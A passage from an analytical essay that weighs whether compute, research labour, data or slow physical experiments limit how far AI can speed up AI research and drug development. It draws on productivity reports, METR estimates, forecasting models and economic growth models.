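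It also isn't clear what "12 times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict definition for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain: Anthropic would do equally well without AI assistance if its technical staff could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking time, into every hour. Greenblatt thought at the time that such a gain was very unlikely. He now says he was seriously wrong about how fast AI research would accelerate. But he could still be right to doubt the larger claims, since his formula requires only a 3.5-fold gain to double the pace.

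Many employees probably use a looser definition. Someone who used to test one idea a week and now tests ten may feel ten times as productive. But if the first idea was the most promising, the other nine are worth less, and their research isn't ten times as valuable. The estimates matter outside Anthropic too, because the forecasts by Cunningham and colleagues rely on similar self-reports from engineers.

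#### What eight times as much code shows

Anthropic also tracks how much code its engineers merge, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The eightfold rise could have several causes. An engineer might write code four times as fast and spend twice as much of the week on it, because it has become the most rewarding part of the job. Claude might write longer programs than a person would, or people might build internal tools that they enjoy making but do little for research. Or all the code might be useful, but the experiments it describes might be waiting for GPUs.

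Greenblatt's formula gives a pace of 3.1x without extra compute if labour really grew eightfold, but the pace stays where it was if the additional code was worthless. The number of merged lines is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether research was short of compute, good ideas or time for review.

#### Work that AI hardly speeds up

When AI speeds up only some tasks, the smaller overall gain can also look like a shortage of compute. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job gets done about twice as fast. The other 45% could be time spent waiting for runs, but it could equally be meetings, code review and decisions about what to try next. In the second case, Anthropic could do most tasks 12 times as fast but work only twice as fast overall, without any shortage of GPUs.

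Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, and much less by contributing independently. People still have to decide which experiments are worth running. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents given whole research questions stopped before using up their GPU time, so more compute wouldn't have helped them. The employee who named compute as a bottleneck also named ideas as another.

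These two limits are hard to separate, because someone who tests ten ideas instead of choosing the best one may complain that there aren't enough GPUs. Some of the shortage at Anthropic may therefore come from agents making it easy to try mediocre ideas.

### Data and deliberate pauses

Data could also become the limit. Epoch AI suggests that better training data might account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. If so, a company with plenty of GPUs and working code could still run out of good training data. Epoch AI warns, however, that some estimates of software progress could be wrong by close to a factor of ten.

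Agents can create new training problems most easily when a program can check the answers. METR measured the doubling on similar tasks, so it may partly reflect how much easier it has become to make training data for them. Progress on tasks without a clear answer could be slower because there is less data, and the index would not show this. But producing and testing data also takes compute, so part of what looks like a shortage of data could be a shortage of GPUs.

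Companies also slow down on purpose. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start the initial training of its next model in January instead of November, to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. It finished three internal models between July and October, or about one every six weeks. At that pace, the newest model would be unavailable for this research about a third of the time. Researchers can use the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it.

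Delaying a large training run can free chips for experiments, so capabilities may improve more slowly while researchers have more compute. If the index levels off in early 2027, outsiders could easily mistake the effect of the delay for a compute limit. The delay is very unlikely to have affected METR's estimate, because the assessment ended on October 29, before the run was due to start in November.

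*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or see when training begins. It still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

### OpenAI and Google

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and there is much less evidence about its main competitors. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says that it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, but this is a target and doesn't show how much its research has sped up. OpenAI quickly reused the chips freed from Astra in August, which is better evidence that a shortage of compute had been delaying experiments.

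At Google, TPU rationing held back researchers who already had ideas ready to test, so more agents would mainly have increased competition for the chips.

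## How do forecasts of AI progress account for limited compute?

Forecasts of AI progress make very different assumptions about limited compute, and those assumptions largely determine their results. In one model, replacing every researcher with a thousand agents has no effect, because only compute drives progress. In another, a similar replacement makes software improve about eight times as fast on the chips a company already has. Nobody has measured σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, well enough to say which model is closer to the truth, so the important question is how much each forecast changes under a different assumption about compute.

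### When only compute drives progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) predicts how long a task AI agents will be able to complete. It uses METR's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*, and *A* improves at a rate proportional to

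*E*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

This is equivalent to the growth formula in Chan and colleagues' model, with experiment compute (*E*) in place of research labour, so it has no term for human or AI labour. When experiment compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency does too, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double. If compute stopped growing, the horizon's growth rate would fall towards zero regardless of the number of agents.

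Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's spending plans, under which its compute keeps growing at about the historical rate until 2028 and then slows. With that slowdown, agents would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If they had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because agents are further from them when the slowdown begins.

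The model also predicts that, with the same algorithms, every tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, two families whose members differ mainly in compute. The prediction held fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with a factor of about 2.8, but the gains showed signs of levelling off. If the levelling off is real, slower compute growth would delay agents reaching a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. The test can't show whether labour matters, because it only compares finished models.

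In another version, human researchers also contribute, and halving compute growth lowers the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This version gives labour a weight of 0.67, the figure Ho and Whitfill estimated for compute. Swapping the labour and compute weights would bring the result closer to 50%.

But the calculation uses a growth rate of only 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI's staff, and the number of AI agents could grow much faster. If labour grew tenfold a year while compute stayed fixed, the horizon would double every one to two years under the same formula, depending on the weight given to labour. That growth would be slower than in the past but still substantial.

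The compute-only version also fits recent progress imperfectly. According to METR figures that Tadepalli cites, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, which makes the recent growth rate about 1.5 times as high. OpenAI's research compute grew roughly 3.3-fold a year over the longer period, nearly the same rate as the horizon. Its total compute grew 4.1-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, a growth rate only about a fifth higher. Total compute is an imperfect guide to research compute, but something besides compute growth probably contributed to the faster progress.

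### When labour can stand in for compute

The forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) begins when AI has automated all the research at a company. Thirty AI agents replace each researcher. Each agent is as able as the researcher but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labour. Its compute stays fixed from then on. The forecast uses the production formula with σ = 1 and equal weights for labour and experiment compute. Better software supplies more labour, which improves the software further.

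The formula gives an initial speed-up in software progress of about 15 times. Higher thinking speed contributes a factor of 5.5, and the larger number of agents contributes a factor of only 2.8, because the agents partly duplicate one another's work. Most of the other estimates that Davidson and Houlden consider, including those from surveys of researchers, are between 10 and 28. They choose a more cautious range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

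This caution allows for some shortage of compute. With the same labour, the initial speed-up would be 7.5x if ρ were −0.2 and 4.3x if ρ were −0.4. It would be 6x if σ stayed at 1 but compute's weight rose to 0.67.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of progress includes the gains that companies normally get from adding compute, which they count as half the total. Software alone therefore has to improve six times as fast as usual, averaged over the year, to deliver three years of progress, and 20 times as fast to deliver ten.

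Much of the 60% comes from the initial speed-up, which has a 60% chance of being at least sixfold under the forecast's assumptions. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, research can never speed up more than 5.7-fold. The chance of a sixfold initial speed-up would then be zero, unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

Progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump only if the return to software research is above 1. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of this return based on computer vision and adjust it five times.

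| Adjustment | Return |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Include improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger clusters to explore | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The two compute adjustments reduce the return from 4 to 1.7. The first is a judgement by Davidson and Houlden, who make it small because they think near-frontier experiments matter most, and growing compute never increased the number of those. The second comes from two estimates of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which looked at a fixed level of capability, found a doubling time of 16 months.

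The result would reverse if the first adjustment, for the loss of growth in experiment compute, halved the return instead of lowering it by a quarter. The final figure would then be about 0.8, and the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump would fall from about 60% to about 40%.

Davidson and Houlden also consider latency. In one variant of their model, training runs have to halve in length every time the pace of progress doubles, and the company spends roughly one in six of its software doublings on shortening them. This requirement hardly changes the results, but the variant assumes that better software can keep making runs shorter. That assumption matters because growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to go round the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) demonstrates this condition. If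 training runs couldn't get shorter than a week, progress could still become very fast, but it couldn't head towards infinity at a finite date.

In another variant, the forecast begins before full automation, and compute grows about 4,000-fold over five years before growth stops. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. This doesn't isolate the effect of extra compute, because the variant also assumes higher returns and more room for software to improve.

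### When coding is fast but experiments are scarce

Davidson and Houlden treat all cognitive labour as one input, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates coding from research judgement. According to Davidson and Houlden, the group's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* accounts for compute bottlenecks and still forecasts a 5x speed-up from a "superhuman coder", which matches the best programmers but has weaker judgement. They report that the forecast rises to 417x for a "superhuman AI researcher", which also matches the best human researchers.

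The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 and since updated, treats coding and choosing experiments as separate skills. In the model, once agents have made coding fast, experiment compute limits how many ideas a company can test. Automating more of the coding then adds little, and research speeds up mainly through better choice of experiments. Such forecasts are therefore sensitive to how much a very good researcher could learn from a fixed number of runs, which nobody has observed.

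Interviews with researchers for *AI 2027* suggest that compute matters less than company budgets imply. The researchers thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor (σ) is 1, this gives compute a weight of about 0.22. With the weight of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill took from budgets, the same cut would slow progress by 79%. But guesses about a tenfold cut may be a poor guide to much larger ones, such as the 900-fold cut in compute per worker if 900 agents replaced each researcher on a fixed cluster.

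### The strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues examine how strongly each part of the feedback loop responds to the one before it, without choosing a formula for how labour and compute combine. They express each response as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. In the main loop, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms faster. The loop's strength is the product of these two elasticities. For example, if 1% better algorithms made models 2% more capable, and 1% more capable models found improvements 0.3% faster, the strength would be 0.6.

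Existing algorithms also affect how easy the next improvement is to find. An acceleration sustains itself, without any growth in staff or compute, if

effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries + strength of the main loop > 1

If Chan and colleagues are right that β is about 1, the first term is close to zero, and the main loop has to exceed 1 by itself.

A shortage of experiment compute weakens the link from capable models to new algorithms, even though experiment compute doesn't appear in this condition. The production formula shows how quickly this could happen. The table gives the strength of the link compared with today, assuming that better models supply more labour, experiment compute stays fixed, and α = 0.5.

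| Labour compared with today | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 57% | 77% | 100% |
| 100 times | 27% | 57% | 100% |
| 1,000 times | 12% | 40% | 100% |

Because the elasticities multiply, if one link falls to 27% of its former strength, the whole loop does too, unless another link gets stronger. A loop could therefore be strong enough to sustain an acceleration at first but too weak to do so after agents had multiplied labour a hundredfold.

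A shortage of training compute would affect the other link. In Cunningham and colleagues' extreme case, the loop's strength falls to zero once algorithms get ahead of the available training compute.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been growing threefold a year, so doubling efficiency again takes twice the effort. The loop in which better models speed up research can therefore sustain itself only if those 4.5 points make research twice as productive, which gives their threshold of 15% higher productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

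Their estimate of the actual gain, 9% per point, covers a longer period. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded over those 16 points. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, and the loop's strength is about 0.56.

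The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate, and each implies a different threshold if research effort grew threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point | Strength of the loop at the 9% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining at small scale) | 42% | 0.21 |
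| 2.5-fold (pretraining at frontier scale) | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (their assumption) | 15% | 0.56 |
| 10-fold (a 2026 estimate for all training methods) | 7% | 1.18 |

The loop already sustains itself under the highest estimate, but has about a fifth of the strength it needs under the lowest. The first two rows come from Gundlach and colleagues, and they differ because some gains depend on larger training runs. A company with a fixed cluster couldn't count on those gains, so its threshold might be well above 15%.

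Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort had been growing fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, each point would need to raise productivity by about 23%. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the growth in agent use because agents probably still accounted for a small share of research spending, and because their estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024.

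The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overstate their productivity gains and because labour is only part of research. If labour has a weight of 0.33 and experiment compute the other 0.67, a fourfold gain in labour makes research only about 1.6 times as fast. Spread over 16 points, this gain is 3% per point, which lowers the loop's strength to about 0.19. The loop would have to be more than five times as strong to sustain itself.

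Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reaches a similar conclusion. Using the model by Cunningham and colleagues, he writes that the loop would need to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to produce an explosion. Their own figures of 9% and 15% imply that it needs to be less than twice as strong, but allowing for labour's share of research raises this to the lower end of his range. Naam expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but not in a sudden explosion. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be too.

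### What METR's finding adds

Two months after Cunningham and colleagues published their calibration, METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. This is consistent with a loop that is too weak to sustain itself. At a loop strength of 0.56, each improvement in AI still speeds up research, but not by enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or compute, and Anthropic was adding both.

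METR's estimate also provides a way to check the 9% without starting from staff's own productivity estimates. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is about 3% per point over the same 16 points. If half of all progress came from training compute, which AI assistance hadn't sped up, algorithms would have had to improve more than twice as fast, and the figure might be 5% per point. Both figures are rough because METR's comparison covers a different period, but either would leave the loop well below the threshold.

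But these are averages since early 2025, and the loop may have become much stronger recently. Anthropic's employees reported gaining twice as much from a newer internal model as from Claude Mythos 5. If they are right, the newer model would meet the condition if it were less than 4.5 points better, or less than 1.5 points better after allowing for experiment compute's weight of 0.67. METR's finding therefore makes a weak and unchanging loop less likely, but it can't show whether the loop has passed the threshold.

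### When better models pay for more chips

The calculations so far hold compute fixed. In a fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues let better AI models increase a company's revenue, which the company spends on data and compute for training, experiments and agents. They add the strength of these economic loops to that of the main loop, and the total has to exceed 1.

An acceleration could sustain itself if each index point increased the company's compute by about 4% with a main loop of 0.56, or about 7.5% with a main loop of 0.19. These figures leave out data and give experiment and inference compute a combined weight of 0.67. For comparison, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Their models have probably gained 16 to 18 index points a year, judging by recent growth in training compute and efficiency, so revenue has grown 6–7% per point.

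A loop that is too weak on a fixed cluster might therefore be strong enough at a company that can keep buying chips. But this comparison assumes that better models cause all the growth in revenue and that chips don't become more expensive as companies buy more of them. Economic loops are also slower than the main one, because a company has to sell its models and then wait for new data centres.

Another obstacle is that the skills AI needs to improve algorithms may differ from those that customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind *narrow* capabilities and the second *broad*. They think AI could improve very quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, but slowly at messier work. In that case, research could accelerate without bringing in much more revenue, and the company would have to manage any compute shortage with the chips it already had.

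### Counting the agents' chips but not the experiments

Tadepalli limits only the compute that agents run on. His result, an explosion in 49% of simulations, therefore assumes that the agents never have to wait for an experiment.

He uses METR's time horizon to estimate agents' ability to do more kinds of task. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. To allow for fixed training compute, he counts only the 46% of horizon growth that Whitfill and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. His capability return of 3.45 already includes this reduction. But in their model, better algorithms come entirely from experiment compute, so this share of horizon growth would also fade if experiment compute stopped growing.

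The result for efficiency is less clear-cut. Tadepalli estimates that the compute AI needs to do the same work falls about 2.5-fold each year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. These rates give his efficiency return of 1.07, which is lower than the capability return in 80% of his simulations. An explosion happens in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

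The 2.5-fold figure combines four estimates. The lowest counts only gains that don't depend on larger training runs. Those gains amount to about 9% a year and would give a return of just 0.1. Tadepalli focuses more on the falling price of running a model that achieves a given test score, because his own model is about the cost of running agents. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, that price fell 3.2-fold a year, which gives a return of about 1.4.

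Accounting for experiment compute would change the estimated return more than choosing between most of these estimates. Tadepalli attributes all the gains in efficiency to growth in research staff, but experiment compute was growing at the same time. If experiment compute has a weight of 0.67 and grew 4.1-fold a year, like OpenAI's total compute, the return is about 0.75 when labour and compute grow together and about 0.25 when only labour grows. The lower value is close to the 0.3 that Ho and Whitfill's figures give for fixed compute. Even the fastest efficiency growth in Tadepalli's range, about 7.5-fold a year, would raise the return with fixed experiment compute only to about 0.5.

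## Does the same limit apply to research in the physical world?

Research in the physical world faces the same limit, and it is usually tighter. A biologist testing a drug has to wait for cells to grow or for patients to respond, and an engineer has to wait for someone to build the prototype. Software that designs the test and analyzes the results in seconds doesn't shorten these waits, so by Amdahl's law they limit how much faster the whole project can go. If discovery takes one year of a ten-year drug project, making discovery instant makes the whole project only 1.11 times as fast.

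### How long a drug takes

Based on published figures, AI could save a little more time, because discovery usually takes longer than a year. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, researchers typically need four to five years to find a biological target and design a compound that acts on it. The compound then goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in many more patients. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the length of each phase for successful drugs between 2011 and 2020.

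| Stage | Typical | Discovery in 18 months | Instant discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 years | 1.5 years | 0 years |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Total | 15 years | 12 years | 10.5 years |
| Speed-up | 1x | 1.25x | 1.43x |

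The total combines two sources and leaves out any animal testing between discovery and Phase I. It is at the top of the 10 to 15 years that *From Lab to Clinic* gives for the whole process. The same article on orphan diseases also cites another study's estimate for the clinical part, a median of 8.3 years. With that figure, instant discovery would make the whole process 1.54 times as fast.

Cutting discovery to 18 months saves three years. Drugs that receive accelerated approval, a faster regulatory route, also finish clinical development about three years sooner. So a change in the rules can save as much time as the AI in the middle column.

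### What AI has shortened so far

The 18-month figure comes from ISM001-055, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, used its software to pick a target from data on patients' tissue, then to generate and refine compounds to block it. The drug entered Phase I in 2021, and in a later Phase IIa trial (a small, early Phase II trial) patients' lung capacity improved more at higher doses. But at the average pace, it would not be approved until 2031 or 2032.

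AI could also help by producing drugs that fail less often. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* describes Jayatunga and colleagues' analysis of 75 AI-discovered drugs and vaccines that had entered trials since 2015. Twenty-one of the 24 with Phase I results succeeded, but only four of the ten with Phase II results did. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the historical success rates at 40–65% for Phase I and about 40% for Phase II.

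The Phase I result looks like a real difference, since 21 successes out of 24 would be unlikely if the true rate were 65%. The reason is less clear. The cancer review cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and kinds of compound, which are less likely to cause safety problems. For Phase II, four successes out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%, which is too wide a range to tell whether AI helps. The counts also stop in 2023, when most of the 75 drugs were still in trials, and they cover drugs designed with much weaker AI than companies have now.

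A third review, *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, finds that AI-designed compounds move through trials at about the same rate as ordinary ones, and suggests that the main benefit may be faster discovery. In one of its examples, Exscientia and Sumitomo used AI to develop DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, then dropped it after Phase I even though it seemed safe. The review notes that commercial strategy often influences such decisions, so this failure may be weak evidence about the AI.

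### Amodei's case for faster biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and asks what would still limit them. He lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these to constrain AI heavily at first, but he thinks AI will find ways around most of them over time, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on live animals.

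He guesses that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress, and that most of them are new tools for measuring or changing living things. He also thinks ingenuity limits these discoveries more than laboratory time does, because the same few people often make several of them and because many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

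Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. CRISPR is an obvious missed opportunity now that it works, but a biologist in 1990 would have seen it among thousands of other curiosities and needed experiments to find out which were worth pursuing. The researchers who make several discoveries may also have better-equipped laboratories. Still, AI that had read everything could probably find some neglected ideas without new experiments.

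Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because experiments take time, researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks he gives up too easily, because nobody can be confident that these bottlenecks can't be eased or avoided. That may be true, but we can't estimate how much time an unknown method would save.

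His forecast also depends on much faster clinical trials. At 10.5 years from Phase I to approval, even a drug that entered trials on the first day would miss his 5-to-10-year window. He expects drugs that work very well to take about a year from start to finish, and points out that the mRNA vaccines for COVID took nine months. He argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works four times as well needs about a sixteenth as many.

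Needing fewer patients shortens recruitment, but it doesn't make the disease progress faster. COVID was spreading quickly, so researchers could soon compare infections among people who had and hadn't received the vaccine. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease, they might have to wait years for enough people in the untreated group to fall ill. Ageing is slower still, so Amodei suggests looking for biological markers that reliably show how fast someone is ageing, which a trial could measure instead. But researchers would first have to show that improving the marker leads to longer lives. Unless they can do that from old records, it would take as long as the trial the marker was meant to replace.

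### Which waits can researchers avoid?

Researchers can run some slow experiments at the same time. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* puts a drug's chance of passing Phase II at 28.9%. If a company tests five different drugs at once, each with that chance, and the drugs fail for unrelated reasons, there is an 82% chance that at least one will pass. The company pays for five trials but waits only 3.6 years, instead of up to 18 if it tested the drugs one after another.

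They can also avoid some waits by choosing better candidates. The same review reports success rates of 52% in Phase I and 8.1% overall, which we can use to calculate how many drugs enter each phase for every one regulators approve.

| | Enter Phase I | Enter Phase II | Enter Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rates | 12.3 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Phase I success rises to 87% | 7.4 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Phase II success doubles to 58% | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

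If the Phase I results for AI-discovered drugs hold up, companies will need fewer Phase I trials for each approved drug, but just as many of the longer Phase II trials. Doubling the Phase II success rate would halve the number of trials needed in both phases. Either way, a successful drug would still spend 10.5 years in trials and review. A company with a fixed budget would get more drugs approved, and patients with a particular disease might get one sooner because fewer failures would come before it.

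Simulation can remove a wait entirely if it is accurate enough. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does this for one step that used to take laboratory work. Amodei treats it as proof that AI can succeed where decades of careful physics modelling fell short. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, sees it as a huge gain on a narrow task that has not, by itself, made drug design much faster. Both are right about AlphaFold, but they disagree about how many later steps will be as predictable as a protein's shape. Nobody can yet simulate a whole patient well enough to skip Phase II trials.

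#### Robots in the laboratory

Amodei expects AI to run experiments by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. Suppose each round of an experiment takes six days for cells to grow and four days for people to prepare it, measure the results and plan the next round. Ten rounds that build on each other would take 100 days. If robots and agents did the people's work instantly, the ten rounds would still take 60 days, which is about 1.67 times as fast.

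With ten times as many robots and incubators, the laboratory could test ten times as many variants in each round, but each round would still take six days. The extra variants can save time if they reduce the number of rounds needed. A laboratory that could learn as much in five large rounds as in ten small ones would finish in 30 days instead of 60.

An automated laboratory could also lose much of this gain to ordinary faults. If a fifth of the rounds fail because a robot drops a plate or contaminates a sample, and nobody notices until the end of the round, ten successful rounds take 75 days instead of 60. If someone must also spend a day restocking or repairing the machines after every round, including the failed ones, the total rises to about 88 days. The number of samples a robot can handle per day is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the laboratory produces results.

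### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of this argument. In the model by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, every task is essential to production, and output can never exceed that of the scarcest task. This Jones is Charles Jones, whose work on long-run growth came up earlier. The elasticity of substitution σ now describes how well one task can replace another, and they set it below 1. With σ = 0.5 and two tasks, output is

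*Y* = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂)

If each task produces 2 units, *Y* is 1. Making the first task infinitely productive raises *Y* only to 2.

Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. He adds that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but researchers still have to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

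He and Tonetti calibrate the model to US data since the 1950s and simulate the future. If automation by AI follows past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy improve as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. The paper is preliminary, and ChatGPT supplied its record of which tasks machines took over each year. The blog Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

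In this model, the weak links are tasks that people still do, so they disappear once a machine can do them at a competitive cost. Waiting for cells to divide is a different kind of weak link, because a robot can monitor an incubator more cheaply than a person can but doesn't make the cells divide any faster.

The same distinction matters in Benjamin Jones's model of research projects. He calculates a ceiling on how much infinitely capable AI could speed up research, depending on how many of today's human tasks it can take over. In his main example, machines start with a third of the research budget and σ is 0.5, which fits his earlier estimates for the median scientific field. His ceilings assume that a laboratory puts the money it saves into the remaining tasks. This works if those tasks need more staff, but money can't make a six-day culture grow in three days. The last column below shows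 the model's ceiling if the remaining tasks go no faster than before.

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Money speeds up the rest | Nothing speeds up the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25x | 1.5x |
| 25% | 4x | 2x |
| 50% | 9x | 3x |
| 90% | 225x | 15x |

The first row is above 1x because the AI also becomes infinitely good at everything machines already do. That assumption is generous, since a better language model doesn't improve a microscope or a particle accelerator. If AI did only half of the machines' work, the 2.25x would fall to 1.44x.

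Benjamin Jones concludes that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics. Machine-learning research fits neither group well, because it resembles software design but spends most of its budget on compute. If σ were also 0.5 in AI research, unlimited labour on a fixed cluster would make research at most 1.5 times as fast, using Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 for compute. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled doesn't rule out this limit, because the company was adding compute at the same time.

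### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change the world over decades, are more doubtful than Amodei. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between new AI methods, products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Each has its own speed limit, so faster progress in methods doesn't guarantee faster economic change.

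They compare AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess in hours, with self-driving cars. Both improve by trying something, collecting data and trying again. AlphaZero could play as many games as its computers allowed, because losing did no harm and the rules of chess describe the whole problem. Self-driving cars had to be tested on real roads, where developers could expand each round of testing only a little without endangering people, so the process took over two decades.

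Adoption can take even longer. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024, in which 40% of US adults said they used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for no more than 3.5% of working hours. That figure is now two years old and is weak evidence of current use.

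Narayanan and Kapoor think societies won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers quickly scale up experiments on people, such as tests of drugs or economic policies. In a later guide, AI as Normal Technology, they add that AI can't remove such limits by improving its own design, because many of them lie outside the AI.

Amodei accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion for medicine. He argues that approved drugs, unlike nuclear power or supersonic aircraft, usually do get used. So the two sides disagree mainly about how long trials will take. Amodei expects better drugs and laboratory models to make them short, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to keep them long. The evidence from drugs tested so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor, but none of those drugs came from the kind of AI Amodei describes.

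Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies less to research inside an AI company. Training runs don't put patients at risk, and a company can use a new training method as soon as its researchers trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor say their case doesn't depend on how fast AI methods improve. Slow adoption could still hold back AI research indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for chips.

### Why a training run is easier to shorten than a trial

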